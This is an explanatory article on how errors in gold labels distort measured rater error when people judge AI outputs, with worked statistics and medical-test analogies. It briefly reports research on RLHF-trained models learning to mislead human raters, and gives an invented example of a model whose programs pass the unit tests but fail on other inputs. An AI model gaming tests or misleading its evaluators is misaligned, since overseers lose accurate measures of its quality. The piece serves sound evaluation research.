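# Reliability of gold labels when measuring rater error on AI outputs

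## How rater error is measured against a gold label

People who build or study AI systems often need to know how well a human can tell a good output from a bad one. In the usual experiment, an AI model produces an output, such as an answer to a question or a short program. A person, called the rater, then approves or rejects it, often under a time limit. The researchers compare the rater's verdict with a gold label, which is a second verdict on the same output that they treat as the truth. They count the rater as mistaken wherever the two differ, and calculate an error rate from a few hundred such comparisons.

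That error rate matters most for models that learn from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human verdicts on a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those verdicts, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted approval. No step measures quality directly. If raters tend to accept a confident tone, or citations they have no time to check, training favours both, and approval can rise while the share of correct outputs stays the same. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this pattern for question answering and programming. Judged by approval alone, the model would appear to have improved, so detecting the problem requires a gold label that does not depend on the same hurried raters.

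### Three verdicts on one output

Each output has three values. Y is its true quality, coded 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. G is the gold label and R is the rater's verdict, both coded the same way. The share of outputs that are correct is π = P(Y = 1). Raters accept a share f of the incorrect outputs and a share t of the correct ones. An ideal rater would have f = 0 and t = 1.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a rater judges 200 outputs. Assume for now that every gold label is right, so G = Y.

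| | Gold label: correct (G = 1) | Gold label: incorrect (G = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approves (R = 1) | 102 | 32 | 134 |
| Rater rejects (R = 0) | 18 | 48 | 66 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

All the usual measures come out of this table:

- Approval, the share of outputs that the rater accepts: 134/200 = 67%.
- Correctness, the share of outputs that are correct: 120/200 = 60%.
- The perception gap, approval minus correctness: 7 percentage points.
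- The overall rater error rate, the share of verdicts that are wrong in either direction: (32 + 18)/200 = 25%.
- The rater false positive rate, f, the share of incorrect outputs that the rater accepts: 32/80 = 40%.

The denominator of the false positive rate is easy to get wrong. It is the 80 incorrect outputs, not the 134 approvals. (Of the approvals, 32/134, or about 24%, are mistaken, which is a different number and answers a different question.)

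The gap is only 7 points, despite a false positive rate of 40%, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. The rater wrongly accepted 32 outputs and wrongly rejected 18, and the gap reflects only the difference of 14. If the rater had wrongly rejected 32 as well, the gap would have been zero and the overall error rate 32%. The gap equals (1 − π)f − π(1 − t), which is wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections, each as a share of all outputs.

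Under this formula, the perception gap can change after a model is trained even if the rater stays the same. If f stays at 40% and t at 85% while the model improves until 80% of its outputs are correct, approval rises to 76% and the gap moves from +7 points to −4. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through the same arithmetic for AI judges. A judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones will overstate a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understate it when the true figure is above 75%. A change in the perception gap can therefore come from the model's quality, the rater's susceptibility, or both, so researchers need to measure f as well as the gap to tell whether raters have become easier to fool.

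### Where gold labels come from

Gold labels usually come from one of four sources. One is an answer key, which sets the correct response before the AI produces any output. For example, if the key for a geography quiz lists Canberra as the capital of Australia, an output of "Sydney" is wrong.

With an automated test, a computer runs the output and checks the result. For example, someone who asks an AI for a spreadsheet formula that adds sales tax can try it on three old invoices whose tax they already know. Programmers do the same with unit tests, small programs that run code on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, recommends direct measurement of this kind, or one careful annotator, for objective properties, such as whether a text is valid JSON (a common data format). For subjective properties,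 it recommends several human raters because they will often disagree.

When there is no answer key and no test to run, the gold label usually comes from an expert. For example, a pharmacist might judge whether an AI's advice on combining two medicines is sound. In *GDPval* (2025), an evaluation of AI models on professional work, people from the relevant occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The argument for treating expert judgements as gold is that experts have more knowledge and more time than the rater. But they are still people judging the same output, and some of the same biases can affect them.

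Researchers can also plant errors on purpose, which lets them know in advance what is wrong. The experiments in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) measured how often a second person caught bugs that had been inserted into programs. Dataset builders use a similar method when they slip control items, which are questions with known answers, into an annotator's queue to check their work. Experts often label these items beforehand, according to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023). Unlike a planted error, a control item labelled this way depends on expert judgement for its answer.

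### How a gold label can be wrong

Gold labels can be wrong because people make mistakes when they write the answer key, choose the three invoices, or decide that a change to a program really broke it. A false pass is a gold label of "correct" on an incorrect output. If none of the three invoices includes tax-exempt goods, for example, a formula that mishandles exempt goods will pass. A false fail is a gold label of "incorrect" on a correct output, as when the key contains "1/2" and the marking program rejects "0.5". The false pass rate α is the share of truly incorrect outputs that get a false pass, and the false fail rate β is the share of truly correct outputs that get a false fail. Neither rate can be calculated from a table like the one above, because both denominators depend on Y, but both rates affect every measure calculated from such a table.

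Errors in gold labels are called label noise. Some label noise is random, but much of it has a pattern. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow a model long used in survey research, which treats a person's answer as a true value plus an error. They split the error in a label into parts that belong to the item, the annotator and the occasion. An annotator who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true in one session and false in the next has slipped, perhaps because of tiredness. An annotator without medical knowledge who marks a true claim about vitamin D deficiency and fractures as false will probably make the same mistake again. Some items, such as long documents full of technical content, are hard for nearly everyone. The item's part of the error is a particular problem when measuring rater error, because the gold annotator and the rater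 are looking at the same item.

For some items, it is doubtful that a single true label exists. An item is ambiguous if careful, informed people can defend different labels for it. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". Most readers take it to mean that the bird talks, but the grammar also allows a talking cage. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the word "variation" for such cases, because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes error from variation by the annotator's reasons. A label is an error if it came from carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, and genuine variation if it came from real ambiguity or differences between people. This distinction is sensible, but annotators' reasons are rarely recorded with their labels.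 An ambiguous item can still have unacceptable labels, and Klie and colleagues point out that it is often much easier to decide that a label is wrong than to find the right one.

### Agreement between annotators

When people supply the gold labels, researchers usually ask at least two of them to label each item. If the labels conflict, they have to be resolved into one, a process called adjudication. A senior expert may inspect the item and decide, the majority label may be used, or a statistical model may weight each annotator's label by that annotator's estimated reliability. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from Forum AI, describe a staged procedure for judging AI answers about the news. A senior expert settles ordinary conflicts. If reasonable experts disagree more deeply, the item goes to a larger group, and if that group cannot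 agree either, a majority vote decides. The finished dataset then lists that item's gold label in the same column as labels that annotators agreed on from the start.

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often people who label the same item independently give it the same label. The plain percentage flatters the annotators, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It takes the agreement that the annotators achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

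κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two experts label the same 100 outputs, and each marks 80 correct and 20 incorrect. They both say "correct" on 70 outputs and "incorrect" on 10, so their observed agreement is 80%. If each expert had assigned those 80 "correct" and 20 "incorrect" labels at random, both would have said "correct" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the outputs and "incorrect" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a chance agreement of 68%. So κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

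That kappa is low for two experts who agree four times out of five. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. Here, the experts disagreed on 20 outputs, and random labelling would have produced 32 disagreements, so they disagreed a little over a third less than chance would predict. Kappa also depends heavily on the mix of labels, because when most outputs are good, experts will often agree by chance. If each expert had marked only half the outputs correct and they had still disagreed on 20, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60.

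Chance agreement can be defined in several ways. Cohen's kappa assumes that each annotator guesses according to how often they usually give each label. Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the false pass rate α) pools everyone's labels and treats the annotators as interchangeable. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two annotators and yes-or-no labels, the results are usually close. In a textbook case that Vanbelle and colleagues rework, two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart tracings, and three common definitions of chance give coefficients of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also count a small difference between labels as less disagreement than a large one.

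Researchers often use thresholds to interpret these coefficients. Krippendorff advised relying on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. The experts whom Goldfarb and colleagues asked to judge the neutrality of AI answers reached an alpha of 0.72 on the test set, which falls in the tentative range. But as Klie and colleagues point out, all such thresholds are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation.

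Even a perfect agreement coefficient shows only that different people reach the same labels, not that the labels are correct. Two experts who trained at the same school, or who both skimmed the same paragraph, can agree on a wrong label, and their agreement raises kappa. Klie and colleagues write that agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that labels are repeatable, and that labels must be reliable to be valid, but that validity itself "cannot be directly measured".

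### R against G, and R against Y

Of the 200 outputs, the rater's verdict differed from the gold label on 50, and the calculation counted all 50 as rater errors. That was justified only by the assumption that G = Y. There are only two possible labels, so exactly one of R and G is wrong when they differ, and both are right or both are wrong when they match. Without the assumption, the true number of rater errors is therefore 50, minus the disagreements in which the rater was right and the gold label wrong, plus those of the 150 agreements in which both were wrong. The table doesn't show the size of either correction.

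Reviewing disagreements between a rater and the gold label can substantially change the rater's measured error. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about medical images, used an AI judge to mark the answers and checked it against a program that compared each answer's text with the key. The judge and the program differed on 2,682 of 128,613 answers. One author, who was not a medical expert, reviewed 150 of these differences by hand and found the judge right in 91.3% of them; the program had failed on synonyms and formatting. If the program's output had been the gold label, all 2,682 differences would have counted as judge errors, even though the judge was right in roughly nine out of ten of them if the sample is representative.

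Rechecking by hand helps, but it only adds another person's label. Researchers generally stop at some point and treat the last label as the truth. In a footnote, Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that people either do not disagree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol. They use the human verdict as the gold label for evaluating an AI judge, whereas a study of rater error evaluates human verdicts of much the same kind. Researchers can count how often R differs from G, but they have to infer how often R differs from Y, and the accuracy of that inference depends on their assumptions about where G is wrong.

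## What wrong gold labels do to the measured error

Researchers calculate a rater's false positive rate from the outputs that the gold label rejects, so any good outputs rejected by mistake (false fails) distort the rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges: a false positive rate calculated from imperfect human labels measures the judge's agreement with the annotator rather than its accuracy.

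If the gold label's errors are independent of the rater's among outputs of the same true quality, simple algebra gives the exact size of the distortion. Suppose a rater approves 90 of 100 correct answers, and 10 of the 100 are wrongly labeled incorrect in the gold set. If the errors are independent, the rater approves about 9 of those 10, the same 90% rate as for the other correct answers. If the rater and the expert who wrote the gold labels both mark down untidy answers, their errors are not independent, and the rater will approve fewer than 9.

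Independence between label errors and rater errors is more plausible for some sources of labels than for others. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, considers it reasonable for two medical tests that work by different mechanisms, and a unit test and a human reader arguably differ in the same way. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, call it highly questionable in most cases. In the simulations in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, even the direction of the distortion depended on whether the errors were independent or correlated. Assuming independence is still a useful starting point because it shows the effect of label errors that are unrelated to the rater's.

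### False fails inflate the false positive rate

The outputs that the gold label rejects are a mixture. Incorrect outputs that it rightly rejects make up a share (1 − π)(1 − α) of all outputs, and false fails make up a share πβ. Let w be the share of rejected outputs that are in fact correct:

w = πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

The rater accepts a share f of the incorrect outputs and, given independence, a share t of the false fails. The measured false positive rate is the probability that the rater approves an output, given that the gold label rejects it. It is a weighted average of f and t:

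P(R = 1 | G = 0) = (1 − w)f + wt = f + w(t − f)

A rater with any skill approves correct outputs more often than incorrect ones, so t exceeds f and false fails raise the measured false positive rate. For a given w, they raise it more for more skilled raters, because t − f is larger. For a perfect rater, f = 0 and t = 1, so the measured rate equals w and every apparent mistake is an error in the gold labels.

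False passes distort this measure much less. They remove incorrect outputs from the denominator, but under independence the rater accepts the same share f of the removed outputs as of the remaining incorrect ones, so the rate among those that remain is still f. If there are no false fails (β = 0), w is zero and the measured rate is right on average, even with many false passes. If there are some false fails, false passes raise w a little because they leave fewer incorrect outputs in the denominator. A researcher who mainly wants to know how often raters accept incorrect outputs should therefore worry first about correct outputs that are labeled as fails.

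Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. They evaluate a new test against a reference standard, usually an older test or a set of diagnostic criteria, which is also sometimes wrong. Gart and Buck (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, called the rates measured against such a standard co-positivity and co-negativity. The corresponding true rates are sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears.

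Sherwin became interested in the problem because of a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies. Clinical researchers had compared the scan with diagnostic criteria that, according to an earlier validation study, caught only 83% of true cases. Whenever the scan detected a case that the criteria had missed, the researchers counted it as a false positive. In Sherwin's hypothetical example, the standard used to judge a test misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 15% of healthy ones, and a test whose false positive rate is actually 14% appears to have a rate of 20%.

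### A more accurate model can make raters look worse

Because w depends on π, the measured false positive rate can change even when only the model changes. In an invented example, a rater accepts 30% of incorrect outputs and 90% of correct ones. All incorrect outputs have the right gold label, but 5% of correct outputs are labeled incorrect. The rater judges 2,000 outputs from a weaker model and 2,000 from a stronger one.

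| | Weaker model (π = 0.5) | Stronger model (π = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect outputs | 1,000 | 200 |
| False fails | 50 | 90 |
| All outputs that the gold label rejects | 1,050 | 290 |
| Incorrect outputs that the rater approves | 300 | 60 |
| False fails that the rater approves | 45 | 81 |
| Measured false positive rate | 345/1,050 = 33% | 141/290 = 49% |

The true false positive rate is 30% for both models. But a researcher who trusted the gold labels would report that people accept about half of the stronger model's mistakes and a third of the weaker model's. Neither the raters nor the labels changed. The stronger model produced fewer incorrect outputs and more correct ones that could be mislabeled as incorrect, so w rose from 5% to 31%.

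The odds that a rejected output is in fact correct are

w / (1 − w) = [π / (1 − π)] × [β / (1 − α)]

The distortion depends on how the false fail rate compares with the model's own error rate, so labels that were good enough for studying a weak model can be useless for studying a strong one. When both rates are about 5%, roughly half of the gold label's rejections are wrong. In the example, the measured false positive rate would be 59% for a model that is right 95% of the time and 80% for a model that is right 99% of the time.

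The same thing happens in content moderation, where violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers an AI labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless items. If 0.1% of items are violations, about half of the items it flags are harmless.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated the same problem in medical testing. When they varied the share of ill patients, the uncorrected specificity approached its true value only as the disease became rare. (Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, and "ill" corresponds to "correct" here, so this matches the finding that the measured rate is most reliable for weak models.) They also simulated a reference standard that correctly classified 90%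 of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, in a population where 30% were ill. Measured specificity was too low by less than 5 percentage points, and measured sensitivity by more than 10. Knowing that a gold label is 90% accurate therefore isn't enough to tell how much it distorts a particular measure.

If the measured false positive rate rises from one model to the next, the newer model may be better at getting mistakes past people, or it may be right more often while the answer key has the same flaws. The measured rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

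### False passes make raters look too strict

False passes mainly distort the measured share of correct outputs that raters accept. Let v be the share of gold-accepted outputs that are in fact incorrect:

v = (1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + π(1 − β)]

Under independence, the measured value of t is t − v(t − f), which is too low for any rater with some skill. In medicine, this corresponds to understating a test's sensitivity. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, warned that such distortions are predictable in direction and can be large even when the standard is highly accurate. Hawkins and colleagues repeat one of Valenstein's hypothetical examples, in which a test that detects 98% of ill patients appears to detect only 67.1%. If the errors are independent, at least 31% of the patients whom the standard labelled ill must have been healthy. An accurate standard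 can produce that large a share of false cases if the disease is rare enough.

A gold label can also be too lenient because it covers a narrower question than the rater answers. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), AI judges checked answers against source passages and flagged any factual error. The gold label recorded only whether an answer had adopted one particular false claim that the researchers had tried to induce, so any flag on an answer that avoided this claim counted as a false alarm. Human reviewers examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none. In 22, the judge had caught a different, real error. In two, the gold label itself was mistaken, and one case was unclear.

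### The perception gap

The effect on the perception gap is simpler to calculate. Approval doesn't depend on the gold label, so only the measured share of correct outputs can be wrong. False fails lower that share by πβ, and false passes raise it by (1 − π)α. The gap is approval minus correctness, so the signs reverse:

measured gap − true gap = πβ − (1 − π)α

False fails in the gold labels make the measured gap larger, and false passes make it smaller. The rater's errors and the gold label errors don't have to be independent for this to hold, because the gap depends only on the total numbers of approvals and gold passes. It holds even if all the errors of both kinds fall on the same outputs.

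The invented rater approved 134 of 200 outputs when 120 were correct, so the true gap is 7 points. If 10% of the correct outputs are wrongly labeled incorrect, measured correctness falls from 60% to 54% and the measured gap rises to 13 points. If 10% of the incorrect outputs are wrongly labeled correct, measured correctness rises to 64% and the measured gap falls to 3 points. If both errors occur, they partly cancel and the measured gap is 9 points.

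They cancel completely when π = α/(α + β). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* also derives this crossover for moderation labels. The 75% threshold in Lee and colleagues' example is a crossover of this kind. If their AI judge supplied the gold labels for a study of human raters, the measured perception gap would be too small for models below the threshold and too large for models above it.

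Even at the crossover, the measured false positive rate is wrong. If half of the outputs are correct, f is 30%, t is 90%, and α and β are both 10%, the measured gap is exactly right, but under independence the measured false positive rate is 36% instead of 30%. So a researcher can't conclude from an accurate gap that the labels are sound.

### Comparing raters before and after training

To find out whether training made a model's mistakes harder to spot, researchers measure raters on outputs from before and after training and subtract. Some of the label error then cancels. If α and β stay constant, the error in the measured change in the perception gap is

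Δπ(α + β)

where Δπ is the change in the true share of correct outputs. Suppose α is 4%, β is 6%, and training raises true correctness from 50% to 70%. The study will then overstate the growth of the gap by 2 points. If correctness had fallen by 20 points instead, the study would understate the growth by 2 points.

The error is zero if true correctness did not change, which helps in testing the pattern Wen and colleagues reported, where approval rises and correctness does not. Researchers can't observe the true change in correctness, Δπ, directly, but if the gold labels' error rates α and β stay constant, the measured change is Δπ(1 − α − β). So if α + β is less than 1, an unchanged measured score implies an unchanged true score, apart from sampling error.

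The false positive rate is harder to compare. If w is constant and the errors are independent, the measured change is

(1 − w)Δf + wΔt

Suppose w is 10%. If raters become 20 points more likely to accept incorrect outputs and treat correct ones as before, the measured false positive rate rises by 18 points, slightly less than the real increase. If they instead become 20 points more likely to accept correct outputs and treat incorrect ones as before, the measured rate still rises by 2 points, even though the raters have only improved.

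Constant w is a demanding condition, because w rises with the model's accuracy. If w changes from w₀ to w₁, the measured change is

(1 − w₁)Δf + w₁Δt + (w₁ − w₀)(t₀ − f₀)

where t₀ and f₀ are the rater's true rates before training. In the example of the weaker and stronger models, the whole 16-point rise comes from the last term. The error in the change in the perception gap would be only 2 points (0.4 × 0.05). That doesn't make the gap a substitute for the false positive rate, since the true gap also moves with the model's accuracy when raters stay the same.

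Medical researchers who compare two tests often have an easier problem, because w is the same for both tests if they use the same patients and the same standard. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed in simulations that an imperfect standard can cause relatively little bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's and the other's were not. Comparisons that used odds ratios were more biased, even when the errors were uncorrelated. A study of training is like a comparison of two tests on different groups of patients, so w may not be the same.

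### When label error rates differ between conditions

Training can also change α and β themselves, because the gold label may handle the new outputs better or worse than the old ones. If true correctness stays constant, the error in the measured change in the gap is πΔβ − (1 − π)Δα. A rise in false passes therefore hides a growing gap. Suppose a model learns to write programs that pass the few unit tests in its evaluation but fail on other inputs. Its programs also become more convincing to human readers:

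| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are truly correct | 50% | 50% |
| Correct outputs that raters accept (t) | 90% | 90% |
| Incorrect outputs that raters accept (f) | 30% | 50% |
| Approval | 60% | 70% |
| False pass rate (α) | 5% | 25% |
| False fail rate (β) | 5% | 5% |
| Measured correctness | 50% | 60% |
| True gap | 10 points | 20 points |
| Measured gap | 10 points | 10 points |

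Training has not made the model more accurate, and raters now accept far more of its mistakes. But in the measured figures, the model appears 10 points more accurate, and raters appear to have noticed the improvement. If test errors and rater errors were independent, the measured false positive rate would still show the problem, because it would rise from 33% to 52.5%. Independence is unlikely here, though, since an incorrect program that passes the tests may also look right to a person.

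A rise in false fails has the opposite effect. If the trained model starts writing "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", β might rise from 5% to 25%. With half of the outputs correct, the gap would then appear to grow by 10 points, although neither the raters nor the quality of the outputs had changed. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they compare disease rates in two communities. Misclassified patients can make the observed rates differ from the true ones, as Gullen, Bearman and Johnson explain in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*.

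Label errors can be large enough to change the result of a real comparison. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small open-weight models on questions in six languages. One benchmark, MMMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated into each language. The models scored 19.8 percentage points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones when a program compared the chosen option with the answer key, but only 3.8 points higher when an AI judge marked the same answers.

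These figures are differences in model accuracy between two languages, not perception gaps, and no hurried raters took part. But if the two scorers supplied gold labels for a study of raters, switching scorers would shift the estimated difference between the English and Hindi perception gaps by the same 16 points, whatever the raters did. This is because the raters' approval doesn't depend on the scorer.

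Part of the discrepancy comes from the judge's general leniency. In a sample of MMMLU answers, it marked 66.0% correct, compared with 37.9% for human reviewers. It accepted 47% of the answers that the reviewers marked incorrect and rejected very few of the correct ones. If those error rates applied equally to English and Hindi questions, the judge would roughly halve any true difference. That would reduce 19.8 points to about 10, but does not explain a fall to 3.8. This calculation is rough, partly because the reviewers also failed answers that chose the right option but justified it wrongly.

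Some of the remaining discrepancy may come from the answer key. Reviewers found major defects in 2 of the 24 English items they audited, but in up to 10 of 24 for Chinese and Hindi. In some items, the translated options no longer matched the originals, and fractions had turned into dates. Comparing option letters can't distinguish these defects from the model's own mistakes, so false fails may be more common in Hindi. Yeom and colleagues therefore treat the 19.8 points as an upper bound on the effect of the question's language.

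The results for individual models are stronger evidence that the judge's errors varied. If the judge had the same α and β for every model, the weakest model would gain the most from the judge's leniency, because it has the most wrong answers that the judge could pass. But the weakest model, Mistral-7B, scored 36.3% by option matching and 36.5% under the judge, while Gemma-3-12B went from 55.0% to 75.3%. The judge may have been more lenient towards plausible explanations, which stronger models are probably better at writing, but the scores alone can't establish that. A trained model and its predecessor could differ in the same way.

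The judge's errors also seemed to vary by language on LSQA, a set of free-text questions about history, geography and culture. The judge and the reviewers marked the same share of answers correct for answers requested in English or Korean. For Hindi, the judge's share was 14 points lower, so it was too strict, whereas it had been too lenient on MMMLU. The size of the Hindi difference is uncertain because each language had only about 50 answers, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and a single reviewer judged each answer.

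A single check on the pooled answers would have hidden much of the difference between benchmarks. Across the study's three benchmarks, the judge agreed with the reviewers on 80.3% of answers. But the share of answers it marked correct was 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points lower than the reviewers' share on the two free-text benchmarks, and 28 points higher on MMMLU.

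## When raters and gold labels make the same mistakes

The algebra so far assumes that a rater is no more likely to approve an incorrect output when the gold label also marks it correct. But both may well accept an answer with a convincing false citation. The comparison then counts the rater's approval as correct, and the measured error rate leaves out the mistake.

Suppose that there are no false fails, so every output that the gold label rejects really is incorrect. Let s be the share of incorrect outputs that both the rater and the gold label accept. The gold label rejects a share 1 − α of the incorrect outputs. The rater accepts a share f, but s of that carries a gold label of "correct" and drops out of the count, which leaves f − s. The measured false positive rate is therefore

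P(R = 1 | G = 0) = (f − s) / (1 − α)

If the errors are independent, s = fα, so the numerator becomes f(1 − α) and the measured rate equals f. If the raters and gold labellers share more errors than they would if their errors were independent, s exceeds fα and the measured rate is too low by (s − fα)/(1 − α). In the extreme case, the gold labellers pass everything the raters pass, so s = f and the measured rate is zero, however easily the raters are fooled.

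Shared errors can hide much of the effect of training. In an invented example, a model produces 100 incorrect outputs before training and 100 after, and the gold labellers miss only errors that the raters also miss.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Outputs that fool the raters | 10 | 30 |
| Outputs that fool both raters and gold labellers | 2 | 15 |
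| Outputs that the gold label rejects | 98 | 85 |
| Rejected outputs that the raters accept | 8 | 15 |
| True false positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| Measured false positive rate | 8/98 = 8% | 15/85 = 18% |

The true rate rises by 20 points and the measured rate by about 9.5, so more than half of the increase goes unmeasured. The perception gap is also wrong, because α has risen from 2% to 15%. If the model also produces 100 correct outputs each time, and raters treat those as before, the true gap grows by 10 points and the measured gap by only 3.5.

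Keeping the gold labellers' accuracy constant would fix only one of these measures. If they had also passed 15 incorrect outputs before training, and still only 2 of those had fooled the raters, the measured change in the gap would be right. But the measured false positive rate would still rise by only about 8 percentage points, from 8/85 to 15/85.

### How strong the shared weakness has to be

Medical statisticians call this problem conditional dependence, meaning that two tests' errors remain related even among patients who all have the disease. It often arises because some cases are more severe than others. For example, two tests for a parasite will both tend to detect heavy infections and miss light ones.

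*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of ill patients. The reference test never flags a healthy person, but it misses half of the ill ones. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among ill patients, the measured sensitivity is 96%. Applied to AI outputs, with illness standing for an incorrect output, the rater misses 20% of incorrect outputs (f), the gold labels miss 50% (α), and the correlation raises the share missed by both (s) from 10% to 18%. The rater's measured miss rate falls from 20% to 4%.

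The same example includes a second reference test that also flags some healthy people, which corresponds to false fails. Against this reference, the new test's measured sensitivity is 51% if the two tests' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7 among both ill and healthy people, measured sensitivity is 78.6%. This is nearly right because the correlation raises the figure almost as much as the reference's errors lower it. A measured error rate can therefore be close to the truth even if the gold labels contain errors and raters tend to make the same ones.

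A shared weakness doesn't always distort the measured rate much. Suppose half of a model's incorrect answers are fluent and half are clumsy. Raters accept 30% of the fluent ones and 10% of the clumsy ones, while the more careful gold labellers accept 15% and 5%. Overall, raters accept 20% of incorrect answers (f) and gold labellers accept 10% (α). Although fluency makes both groups three times as likely to accept an incorrect answer, the share that both accept (s) is only 2.5%, compared with 2% under independence, and the measured rate is 19.4%, close to the true 20%.

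Suppose a fifth of the incorrect answers are so polished that raters accept 80% of them and gold labellers accept half. Raters accept 5% of the remaining incorrect answers and gold labellers accept none. f is still 20% and α is still 10%, but s is 8% and the measured rate is 13.3%. The distortion becomes serious when some kinds of output fool both groups very often.

Simulations in *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) gave similar results. They used latent class models, which estimate the accuracy of several tests without treating any of them as the truth. When a patient characteristic affected two tests, ignoring the resulting dependence between them generally caused little bias, even if the characteristic had a moderate effect. The dependence was greatest when a yes-or-no characteristic affected both tests very strongly.

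Shared errors also make the raters who most resemble the gold labellers look more accurate than they are. Suppose gold labellers pass 10 of 100 incorrect outputs, and two groups of raters each accept 20. If the first group's 20 include all 10 of the gold labellers' mistakes, its measured false positive rate is 10/90, or 11%. If the second group's 20 include only 2 of them, its measured rate is 18/90, or 20%. The first group might be medical students whom the gold labellers taught. In a study, the students would appear better at spotting errors than the second group, though they missed just as many and only shared more of their teachers' mistakes.

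### Confident and detailed answers

An output's style could mislead both raters and the people who produce gold labels, because anyone who judges an output has to read it. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) tested whether an assertive tone makes factual errors harder to notice. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, while a baseline condition had no style instruction. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each output contained various kinds of error.

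The style instructions might have changed how many errors the models really made, so the authors carefully labelled 300 examples themselves as an estimate of the true rates. These are the results for factual errors, excluding outputs in which the model refused the request:

| Style instruction | Crowdworkers found an error | Authors found an error | Incorrect outputs that crowdworkers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
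| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | at least 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | at least 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | at least 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The calculation assumes that the authors' labels are correct, that the two samples are comparable, and that crowdworkers flagged only outputs with real errors. If some of their flags were false alarms, they missed more errors than the calculation implies.

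The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the authors found the most. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers agreed fairly well with each other about factual errors (chance-corrected coefficient of 0.64). If crowdworkers' majority votes had supplied the gold labels in the style experiment, most of the errors the authors found would have been labeled correct, and individual crowdworkers would have looked quite accurate.

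The assertive tone could have swayed the authors as well. They call their labels "not strictly an unbiased set", and they don't report hiding the style instructions from themselves. But they found the most errors in assertive outputs, where the crowdworkers found the fewest, which suggests that tone affected the authors less. A smaller effect is possible but would hardly change the result. If the authors missed a fifth of the factual errors in assertive outputs, and the crowdworkers missed the same ones, the true error rate would be about 31%, and the crowdworkers would have passed at least 93% of the incorrect outputs instead of 91%.

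A more worrying possibility is that the authors expected to find hidden errors in assertive outputs and searched those outputs harder. If the crowdworkers actually missed the same share of errors in assertive outputs as in baseline ones, the true error rate in assertive outputs would be about 10%, and more than half of the authors' flags on those outputs would be wrong. That seems unlikely for careful fact-checking, but the samples were small. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five conditions, each of the authors' error rates comes from 60 outputs or fewer and has a margin of error of roughly ±10 percentage points.

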